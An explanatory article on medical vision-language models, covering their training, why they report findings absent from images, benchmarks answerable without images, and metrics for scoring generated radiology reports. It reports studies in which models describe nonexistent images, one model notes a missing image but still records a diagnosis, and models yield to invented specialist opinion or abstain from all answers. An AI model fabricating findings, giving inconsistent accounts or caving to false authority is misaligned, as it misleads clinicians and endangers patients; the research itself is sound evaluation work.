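# Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Clinical Reliability

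## What is a medical vision-language model, and what would make it reliable?

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes a medical image and text as input and produces text. The image might be a chest X-ray, a CT slice, a photograph of a skin lesion or a microscope slide. The output might be a one-word answer, a caption or a full draft of a radiology report. Much of the research concerns chest X-rays, partly because they are so common. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at over 1.4 billion a year. Hospitals have also released large public collections of chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports.

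Older imaging software mostly answered one fixed question, such as whether a scan shows pneumonia. A vision-language model (VLM) writes sentences, so it has more uses but can also make more kinds of error. A sentence about a finding can also state where it is, how bad it is and whether it has changed, and it reads well whether or not these details are correct. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 VLMs on checks that come before any diagnosis, such as whether the image shows the right body part in a plausible orientation. Several of the models reported abnormalities on normal images.

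### From pixels to sentences

A medical vision-language model can take an image and a text instruction, such as a frontal chest X-ray and "Write the findings section of the report." The usual design combines a vision encoder, a connector and a large language model (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*).

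The vision encoder is a neural network that divides the image into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Google's open MedGemma models use an encoder with 400 million parameters and resize every image to 896 × 896 pixels, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The language model receives 256 vectors per image, a figure calculated from the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which 85 CT slices take up 21,760 vectors. If the vectors are spread evenly over the image, each represents a square 56 pixels wide, which on an adult chest X-ray covers very roughly an inch of the patient's body. The image is therefore heavily compressed before the language model generates any text, though the size of the square isn't a hard limit on what the model can detect, because each vector also carries information about its surroundings.

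The language model represents text as vectors too, one for each token (a word or part of a word). It can't use the encoder's vectors directly because they come from a different network, so the connector converts them. In LLaVA-Med, an early medical VLM from Microsoft, the connector is a single matrix multiplication; other models use a small network of a few layers. The language model then takes the converted vectors as input along with the instruction.

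From there the model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the instruction and the words so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. With *m* for the image, *q* for the instruction and *y* for a report of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole report is

$$p(y \mid m, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid m, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

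Suppose the model has written "There is". If the next word is "no", the sentence may go on to rule out a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung), and if it is "a", the sentence may go on to report one. Both the image and the usual wording of radiology reports influence that choice, and the formula does not specify how much each counts.

### How the models learn

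Training usually starts with pretraining on pairs of images and texts. In contrastive pretraining, the encoder learns to give an X-ray and its own report similar vectors, and an X-ray and another patient's report dissimilar ones. Google tuned MedGemma's encoder on more than 33 million medical pairs. About 32.6 million of those used patches of pathology slides, and the other 635,000 covered all other types of image combined.

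*LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) shows the next steps in their simplest form. The team adapted a general-purpose VLM in under 15 hours on eight graphics processors. They first trained it to reproduce the captions of 600,000 figures from biomedical papers, changing only the connector. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example inputs paired with reference answers. The examples were conversations about 60,000 images, and this stage changed both the connector and the language model. GPT-4 had written the conversations from captions and article text, as if it were looking at the images, although it had no access to them.

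Standard SFT gives every token of the reference answer the same weight. In a sixty-token report, the word "left" counts for one sixtieth of the total weight, the same as a comma. This is one reason to add a training stage based on judgments of whole responses. Preference tuning uses preference pairs, which are two responses to the same input, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

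Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed in *CheXalign* that most radiology VLMs still relied on SFT alone, when preference tuning was already routine for general chatbots. A year later, the MedGemma team used reinforcement learning for all its image post-training, having found that it generalized better than SFT.

### Tasks, models and datasets

Three tasks recur in the literature. In visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a question about an image, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" In captioning, it describes an image of any kind in a few sentences. In report generation, it writes a radiology report, or the findings section of one. In VQA, a yes/no question already names the finding, but a model writing a report has to decide which findings to mention and can leave one out without any sign that it has.

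A handful of models appear again and again:

- LLaVA-Med (2023) is small, open and by now old. Researchers use it as a baseline because its training is well documented.
- HuatuoGPT-Vision comes from a group in Shenzhen. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale*, trained it on 1.3 million question-and-answer samples built from PubMed images. GPT-4V wrote the samples and, unlike LLaVA-Med's teacher, did have the images.
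- CheXagent (2024), from Stanford, handles only chest X-rays. Its training set has 8.5 million examples covering 35 tasks.
- MedGemma has had three generations: the original in 2025, version 1.5 in 2026, and a version with tool use that Google released about 18 months after the original and described in *Introducing MedGemma 2*.
- General-purpose frontier models, such as the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, accept medical images without any special adaptation.

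Frontier models score far higher than small specialist models on medical exam questions, but their lead shrinks or reverses on X-rays. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard exam-style questions with images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% and MedGemma 1.5 scored 26.4%. On recognizing five common findings in X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, MedGemma 1.5 led with an F1 score of 89.5 to 85.0. F1 accounts for both missed and false detections. MedGemma 1.5 had been trained on other X-rays from that hospital. On CheXpert, a collection MedGemma 1.5 had not been trained on, Gemini 3 Pro led by 51.2 to 48.2.

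Most results are based on five public datasets. The last column lists the test sets that *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used to compare training methods.

| Dataset | Contents | Main task | Test set in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | About 377,000 chest X-rays, with reports | Report generation | 1,031 X-rays |
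| IU-Xray (also called OpenI) | A smaller set of chest X-rays, with reports | Report generation | Not used |
| VQA-RAD | Radiology images with questions | VQA | 451 questions, 204 images |
| SLAKE | Radiology images with questions | VQA | 1,061 questions, 96 images |
| PathVQA | Pathology images with questions | VQA | 6,719 questions, 858 images |

These tests are small. With 451 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is between four and five percentage points either way, and many of the questions share an image. The tests also have quality problems. The MedGemma team dropped PathVQA from its training data over doubts about its quality, and avoided VQA-RAD's original training and test split because some images appear in both parts.

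### Two meanings of "alignment"

Papers on medical VLMs use the word "alignment" for two different things, often without saying which.

One meaning of alignment is a match between representations. Chen, Gui and colleagues use the word for adding knowledge of images to a language model so that the images fit the model's understanding of language. Contrastive pretraining and connector training both aim at this, and better data helps. When they added their 1.3 million samples to the training of a general-purpose VLM, its average accuracy on four VQA benchmarks rose from 51.0% to 62.7%, compared with 55.6% when the same model was trained with LLaVA-Med's data.

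The other meaning of alignment, familiar from AI safety, is shaping a model's behavior towards what people want, in this case clinicians. Hein and colleagues use the word this way when they treat hallucination, a statement that the image or the supplied record does not support, as an alignment problem and use preference tuning to address it.

A model can learn to caption medical images and still be poor at answering questions about them. After the caption stage alone, LLaVA-Med scored 23.3 on a test of conversation about medical images, below the 36.1 of the general-purpose model it started from. After supervised fine-tuning, it reached 50.2. GPT-4 graded the answers from captions, so the scores are rough, but the initial drop makes sense because the first stage trained the model only on captions. Tuning the language model's preferences also can't restore visual detail that the encoder loses,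 such as a faint line at the edge of the lung.

### What a wrong report looks like

The table compares a radiologist's report with a model's draft, both invented, for a patient who has a single chest X-ray. The model receives no earlier images. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, pulmonary edema is fluid within it, and a nodule is a small spot that may be cancer.

| Radiologist | Model draft | Error |
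|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax. | Small left pneumothorax. | Invented finding |
| Nodule in the right upper lobe. | *(no mention)* | Missed finding |
| Small left pleural effusion. | Small right pleural effusion. | Wrong side |
| Mild pulmonary edema. | Severe pulmonary edema. | Wrong severity |
| Heart size is normal. | Heart size is normal, unchanged from the prior study. | Comparison with a scan the model never had |

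The invented pneumothorax is a commission error, a finding that is reported but not present. The missed nodule is an omission error, a relevant finding that is present but not reported. Omissions are harder to catch in a draft because it contains no statement about the missing finding to check. Side and severity are also difficult for models. When Chen, Varma and colleagues tested CheXagent on choosing between left and right and between mild and severe, it was correct a little under 80% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

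Models can make unsupported comparisons with earlier scans because they learn from the reports of radiologists, who routinely compare a scan with the previous one. Google removed mentions of change over time from the X-ray reports it used to pretrain MedGemma 1.5.

Some of these errors matter much more than others. Most grading schemes rate an error based in some way on whether it would change what happens to the patient. *CRIMSON* (2026), a method for scoring generated reports, treats naming the wrong lung as a significant error and a small shift of position within the same lobe as negligible. *RadMatch* (2026), another scoring method, treats a missing detail as a minor error unless it would change the patient's management.

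The schemes don't always agree. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) treats internal contradictions as a separate class of critical failure because they destroy a clinician's trust in the report. *FineRadScore* (2024) is lenient about invented comparisons. It rates calling a consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or pus) "stable" when there is no earlier scan as an error that would not change management. That seems too lenient as a general rule, because a doctor may decide not to follow up a nodule that a report calls stable.

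### Reliability beyond average accuracy

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and it is measured by asking the model each question once, in one wording, usually with a clean image. A model that clinicians can rely on should also make few serious errors, give the same answer when a question is reworded, base its answer on the image, and express uncertainty when the image does not show enough to answer the question.

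The first requirement follows from the grading schemes. Two models can each get 90 of 100 findings right, even if one writes "tiny" instead of "small" ten times and the other misses ten pneumothoraces.

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests whether models change their answers when a question is reworded, using 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases of them. For example, a model might answer "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" but "Yes" when asked about a collapsed lung. Across nine VLMs, the rate of such flips ranged from 3% to 37%. Plain synonyms caused relatively few flips, but changes of framing, such as "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", caused them in 25% to 35% of cases. Some of those flips may be defensible, since "any sign of" arguably requires less evidence for a "Yes", although an AI judge had checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning.

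A model can give consistent answers while ignoring the image, for example by always answering "No". The 27-billion-parameter version of the first MedGemma flipped its answer on 9.4% of questions, compared with 18.2% for the 4-billion version, which makes the larger model look better. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank gray pictures, the larger model gave the same answer as it had for the real X-ray 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Some of that agreement is expected, because "No" is often the right answer. Even so, the larger model's consistency seems to come partly from the text.

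Visual grounding is the degree to which an output depends on the relevant part of the image, and accuracy is a poor measure of it. Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a model that took first place on a standard chest X-ray question-answering benchmark without access to any images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reports a less drastic test, which replaces the correct image with a similar-looking one. Four medical VLMs, each with about 7 billion parameters, lost at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, while the same swap lowered scores by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Part of the gap may arise because two similar chest X-rays probably share an answer more often than two similar photographs do.

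Hao and Floresca (2026) argue in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* that a medical VLM should abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and they gave three models an explicit option to do so. On clean images from three datasets, MedGemma abstained on at most 2.9% of questions and was wrong with high confidence on 20% to 25%. Ovis, a general-purpose VLM, abstained on every question about retinal photographs, so it made no errors on them but also gave no answers a clinician could use.

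## Why do these models report findings that are not in the image?

A model may report a pleural effusion on an X-ray that shows none because a harmless shadow resembles fluid. The error may also come from text, if the question named an effusion, the patient's history suggested one, or similar reports in the training data often mentioned one. Text has the most influence when the image is unclear, and the usual training does little to correct this.

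### Training gives little credit for using the image

Vision-language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a reference answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much the image can help with that. They compared the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The gap in training loss between the two is

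$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{uses image}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here *A* is the answer, *Q* is the question, *V* is the image, and *H* measures uncertainty. The last term is the information about the answer that the image adds to the question. If the question mostly determines the answer, this term is small.

Suppose 95% of the reports in a training set say there is no pneumothorax. A model that ignores every image and gives "no pneumothorax" a probability of 95% has an average loss of about 0.20 on that statement. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave both options even odds, and 0 if it recognized every pneumothorax. The model can therefore eliminate more than two-thirds of the even-odds loss just by learning how reports are usually worded. In a full report, the remaining loss is also averaged with the loss on every other word,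 so it counts for less.

Ordinary training data also lacks examples where the model should decline to answer because the image is blank or belongs to another case. Ahmed and colleagues argue that, when given such an image, the model answers as if it had the typical image for that question. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, so the typical image contains a finding.

Their experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, fit this account. The team paired questions from ten fields, several of them medical, with blank or mismatched images. The original model answered as if the image supported the question 44.7% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning on correctly matched images, it did so 96.4% of the time, even though its accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. Adding blank and mismatched images to the training set, with refusals as the target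 answers, cut the rate to 6.1%, but the model then also declined to answer 22.2% of the valid questions.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect if the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* reports results for a version of the same Qwen model that other researchers had trained this way on medical image questions. Its accuracy with the real image was 58.8%, compared with 56.5% for the original model. With no image, its accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 34.5%. The two models differed by only about three points on blank pictures, so some of the gap with no image may come from the retrained model answering more often when no image is given.

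### Expectations and weak visual signals

Bayes' rule gives an idealized picture of how text and image combine:

$$\frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{image, text})}{P(\text{no finding} \mid \text{image, text})} = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{no finding} \mid \text{text})} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{finding, text})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{no finding, text})}$$

The first factor on the right is the expectation from the text. The second measures how much better the image fits a patient with the finding than one without it. Suppose the text favors a finding by 4 to 1 and a blurry image favors its absence by 2 to 1. The combined odds still favor the finding by 2 to 1, so a model that writes the likelier sentence will report it. A sharper image that favored absence by 50 to 1 would reverse the answer.

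Learning to predict text pushes a VLM's probabilities toward the result of this calculation, though the model doesn't carry it out explicitly. Radiologists also weigh the patient's history against the image. Relying on expectations becomes a problem when they are inaccurate, or when the model reports a finding as certain though the odds are only 2 to 1.

A model can wrongly expect a finding because the question names it. Gurram (2026) argues in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* that, in the training data, a question naming a finding is strong statistical evidence that the finding is there. But in a hospital, a doctor may ask about a pneumothorax just to rule it out. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, when given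 no images, answered "Yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present.

A model's visual information is weak when its encoder loses detail in compressing the image. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in frontier models that is consistent with such a loss. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on understanding medical images, above the reference model's 81.5, but only 61.5 on marking where something is in a two-dimensional medical image, against a reference of 81.8. On microscopy and pathology it scored 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a specialist model and 82.0 for people. These scores measure the whole system, so they don't show which part lost the detail.

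Gurram tested where a smaller model, MedScope-4B, loses information about lesions by training a simple classifier on its internal layers. If the encoder had captured a lesion but the language model's answer contradicted it, the classifier should have detected the lesion better than the model's answers did, but it was hardly any better. The model also missed 15% to 20% of real lesions in unedited images. Perception seems to limit this model's accuracy, though a much larger model could differ.

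Models often keep answering when an image loses detail. Hao and Floresca took cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then gradually blurred the images or added noise to them. At some level of damage, MedGemma was confidently correct no more often than a model could be correct by always giving the same answer. At that level, it still gave an answer rather than choosing the option to abstain in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage.

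### When the prompt suggests a diagnosis

Clinical context is useful to a radiologist, but it also shifts the expectation of what an image will show. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) isolated that shift by removing the image. Vohra sent 11,700 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each asking for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a skin mole. Every prompt listed one attachment, although there was none, and most opened with the patient's age, race and sex.

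Claude Opus 4.7 always declined when the prompt gave no personal details, but when the user was a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. This effect disappeared when Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination of patient and image type. For 32-year-old Black patients, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 chest X-ray responses. Without personal details, it named any diagnosis in only 11. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined.

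In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the separate diagnosis field. A person reading the explanation might notice the problem, but hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would miss it.

Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, so Vohra can't tell whether the models have learned a stereotype or a fair estimate of prevalence. In either case, a diagnosis made without the image is unsupported. The experiment doesn't measure how much the same personal details would change a diagnosis when the model has the image.

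Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, tested whether misleading text could override an image that was present. They gave a frontier model 60 questions with images from the Italian state medical exam. After each answer, they told the model that three specialists, who were invented, had agreed on a different option. The model changed 94.4% of its answers when it had the real image and 98.1% when it had a blank one, always to the option attributed to the specialists. A second frontier model was less susceptible, changing its answer on about a third of the 38 questions the team tried, again with little difference between real and blank images.

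### Scores without images

In the best-known work on missing images, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, and sent them to models without any image. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described the nonexistent image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, most responses named a disease, often an urgent one such as a heart attack or melanoma.

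The team then tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard benchmarks without the images. Three were medical: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (exam-style questions). The others were MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images.

That ratio doesn't account for lucky guesses. Random guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions like those the team used from VQA-RAD, so a model with 70% accuracy would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing. The table gives the raw scores, which are easier to interpret, for two medical benchmarks with five answer options, where guessing scores about 20%. The scores without images are calculated from the published counts of correct answers, and the last column is explained below.

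| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, cleaned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

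Without images, all three models scored well above chance, but Gemini 3 Pro kept just under half of its accuracy on these two benchmarks, well below the paper's headline range. The paper also states that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark, which doesn't hold for Gemini 3 Pro here. The counts may come from a separate run, or the model may have declined to answer more questions in this one.

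Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned the text-only model mentioned in the previous section, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, this small language model beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, without processing any images. Unlike the radiologists, it had been trained on questions from the same source, so it had learned which answers tend to go with the benchmark's questions. This is strong evidence against the benchmark as a test of image reading, but weak evidence of how a model with access to the X-rays would use them.

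The wording of the request also mattered. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they asked the question as if the image were there. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5. They suspect that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present. But the request to guess also asked for a written reason, which may explain the difference instead. Benchmark designers who ask a model to guess, and then remove the questions it gets right, will probably miss some questions that can be answered without the image.

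The paper's remedy, B-Clean, first has every model in a comparison answer the whole benchmark without images. It removes each question that at least one model got right, then scores all the models, with images, on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions that it can answer from patterns. Without that step, B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

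Asadi and colleagues caution that the cleaned scores are only relative, and that models outside the original group can't be added to the comparison later. B-Clean also discards many questions that do need the image, because three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one correct answer on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). It keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, so if GPT-5.1 falls back on the text for one of them, it will usually be wrong. That may be why it scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is worse than guessing.

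In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran related stress tests on slightly older models. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-5 scored 80.89% with images and 67.56% without them. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost similar amounts, and o4-mini lost about nine points. GPT-4o fell from 66.90% to 37.28%. On questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, GPT-5 lost less than four points, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the benchmark.

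The NEJM questions include a patient description, and a good doctor could answer some of them without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 still got 37.71% right without it, against 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer, which is arguably the better response. When the team replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5 fell to 20%. Its advantage over guessing seems to have come from recognizing familiar sets of options, and it may have encountered some of these published questions in training.

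### Does a model ignore an image that it has?

If a model can answer correctly without an image, the text of the questions must contain clues to the answers. The model may still use the image when it has one, just as a radiologist might guess correctly from a patient's history and still examine the scan.

Removing the image can also mislead, because the score depends on the model's default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every chest X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Whenever Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 then answered a question about a finding, they answered "No". Of the answers they had gotten right with the real X-rays, only the "No" answers stayed correct. If "No" had been the correct answer to more of the test questions, the same models would have looked less dependent on the image.

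Lotfinia and colleagues used a better test, which keeps the question and changes the X-ray. They tested eight open systems on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each question about a finding, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, first with the finding's status (present or absent) unchanged and then with it reversed. If a system uses the image well, its correct answers should mostly stay the same after the first swap and change after the second.

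| System | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed, same status | Correct answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 (119B) | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med (7B) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma (27B), text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
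| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), text only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO, image only | 72.2%* | 17.7% | 59.5% |

\*On questions about findings only; the other systems also judged sentences from reports.

The converted copy of LLaVA-Med that the team ran answered "Yes" to every question, so it ignored the image. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the finding's status stayed the same as when it reversed. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 clearly use the image, yet they kept about half of their initially correct answers when those answers should have changed.

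The last row of the table suggests that text does not cause all of these failures. RAD-DINO is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding. It receives no text, yet it kept 40% of its answers when the status reversed. Those must be visual mistakes or wrong labels, which could also explain many of the language models' failures.

The audit also compared the systems with two radiologists on 200 questions, half of them about findings that were absent. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The four systems that use the image reported 40% to 49% of the absent findings as present. One of the four, RAD-DINO, has no language model, so a system can invent findings at a high rate without one. The comparison is a little unfair to the systems, because they received images 224 pixels wide and the radiologists saw images 512 pixels wide.

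Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5. The models' rates fall between those of the two radiologists, who changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers in the same test. Covering an area of the same size in a far corner changed 3% to 10% of the models' correct answers. Blacking out regions is less informative than the swaps because evidence often extends beyond the marked box and many of the boxes were inaccurate.

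All these questions were yes/no, and the audit included no closed models. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5 with 40 NEJM questions, replacing each image with one that made a different option correct. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they read as a sign of brittle visual reasoning. The result is also good evidence that GPT-5 uses images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer both times, so one that got 83.3% of the original questions right could get at most 16.7% of the altered ones right.

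### Do the newest models still do it?

Some newer models seem better at noticing that an image is missing. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro described images that weren't there most of the time, whereas their successors, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually declined in Vohra's tests. The comparison is loose because Vohra's response format allowed the model to leave the diagnosis empty. Noticing a missing image also doesn't always stop a model from answering. The main model that Felizzi and colleagues tested pointed out the blank image on 35 of 60 questions but still answered 29 of those confidently.

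Gurram's November 2026 test covers the most recent models and always supplies an image. It uses editing software to erase a lesion, such as a polyp in a colonoscopy picture, and then asks the model whether the lesion is there. As a control, it erases a patch of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. The nine frontier models tested were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI; Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic; and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon from Google. They detected real lesions well, but they also reported 41% to 62% of the erased ones as present.

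These models use the image. They reported the finding absent, or referred the case to a doctor, 27 to 47 percentage points more often when the software had erased the lesion than when it had erased a patch elsewhere. Some findings they seem to invent may be correct. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images Gurram had edited, still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of the images with the lesion erased. The software had probably left traces of disease.

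The physicians' readings supported the erasures best in colonoscopy, where the frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. MedScope-4B, which Gurram had trained on edited images, reported 1%, so the frontier models' errors on polyps are avoidable. But MedScope-4B missed all 48 pneumothoraxes in an outside collection of chest X-rays, which is a serious weakness. Gurram traced this to a shortage of pneumothorax cases in the early training and a later stage that made the problem worse by pushing the model towards denying findings. After retraining with more pneumothorax cases, the model found 53 out of 100 pneumothoraxes in new patients.

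## How are clinical errors measured, and how many do current models make?

Most of the tests so far covered one named finding at a time. A draft report contains many statements in the model's own wording, so researchers count its errors by comparing it with another account of the same image. In most research, that account is the report a radiologist wrote at the time. Software usually does the comparison, because radiologists can't read the thousands of drafts that a single experiment produces.

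### From shared words to clinical errors

Suppose the radiologist wrote: "There is a moderate left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." One model's draft repeats this word for word but puts the effusion on the right, an error that could lead a doctor to drain the wrong side of the chest. Another model's draft is worded differently but correct: "Moderate pleural fluid on the left. Normal cardiac silhouette. Pneumothorax is absent."

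The table shows how seven measures would score the two drafts, where 1 is best. The scores are hand calculations that assume each tool reads the text correctly. The RadGraph scores count only medical terms.

| Measure | What it compares | Wrong side | Correct but reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Sequences of one to four words | 0.76 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of words in the same order | 0.92 | 0.32 |
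| CheXbert | Labels for 14 observations | 1 | 1 |
| RadGraph | Medical terms and the relations between them | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| GREEN | Matched findings and significant errors | 0.67 | 1 |
| Statement-by-statement judging | Support for each statement in the other report | 0.67 | 1 |
| CRIMSON | Abnormal findings, weighted by urgency | 0.50 | 1 |

BLEU and ROUGE come from research on translation and summarization. They score the dangerous draft higher because it reuses the radiologist's sentences. *Beyond Scalar Scores* notes that researchers still use them widely. BERTScore, a later measure, compares vectors instead of words, so it can score "collapsed lung" and "pneumothorax" as close in meaning. Mehmood and colleagues caution that it can still give a high score to a plausible but wrong statement.

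CheXbert is a small language model that labels 14 observations in a report, such as pleural effusion and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Researchers then calculate an F1 score by comparing the labels of the generated and reference reports. The labels don't record the side of the body, so a right effusion matches a left one. CheXbert scores from different papers are also hard to compare. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, some studies use all 14 labels and others only the five most common, and studies average the scores across labels in different ways.

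RadGraph extracts medical terms and the relations between them, such as which part of the body a finding is in. It can detect when a report names the wrong side, but in the example "left" is only one of eight terms, so getting it wrong hardly lowers the score.

GREEN, which Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, introduced, counts errors directly. A language model with 7 billion parameters reads both reports and lists the findings that match. It also lists errors of six types: an invented finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, an unsupported comparison with an earlier scan, and a missing comparison. It marks each error as clinically significant or not. The team trained this model on 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had annotated. The score is

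$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

or 0 if nothing matches. A draft with four matched findings, one invented finding and one missed finding, both significant, scores 4/(4 + 1 + 1) = 4/6, or 0.67.

GREEN gives every significant error the same weight, whether the draft misses a collapsed lung or a small nodule. Extra matches raise the score. If the draft in that example also matched four routine normal statements, it would score 0.80 (8/10) with the same two errors. This is a weakness when developers use GREEN as a training signal.

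*CRIMSON* addresses both problems. It ignores normal findings and gives an urgent finding a weight of 1, a less urgent one that still affects treatment 0.5, and a minor one 0.25. Suppose a patient has a life-threatening tension pneumothorax (weight 1) and a nodule (weight 0.5). A draft that reports only the pneumothorax scores 1/1.5, or 0.67, and one that reports only the nodule scores 0.33. GREEN would give both 0.5. If the patient has an abnormality, a score of zero means the draft is no better than a standard normal report. Drafts that invent more than they get right score below zero.

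In statement-by-statement judging, a language model splits the draft and the radiologist's report into single statements and checks each one against the other report. RadFact, a measure from Microsoft's work on report generation, scores completeness as the share of the radiologist's statements that the draft supports, and correctness as the share of the draft's statements that the radiologist's report supports. A statement can fail the correctness check because the radiologist's report contradicts it or doesn't mention the subject, and RadFact's yes/no verdicts don't distinguish between the two.

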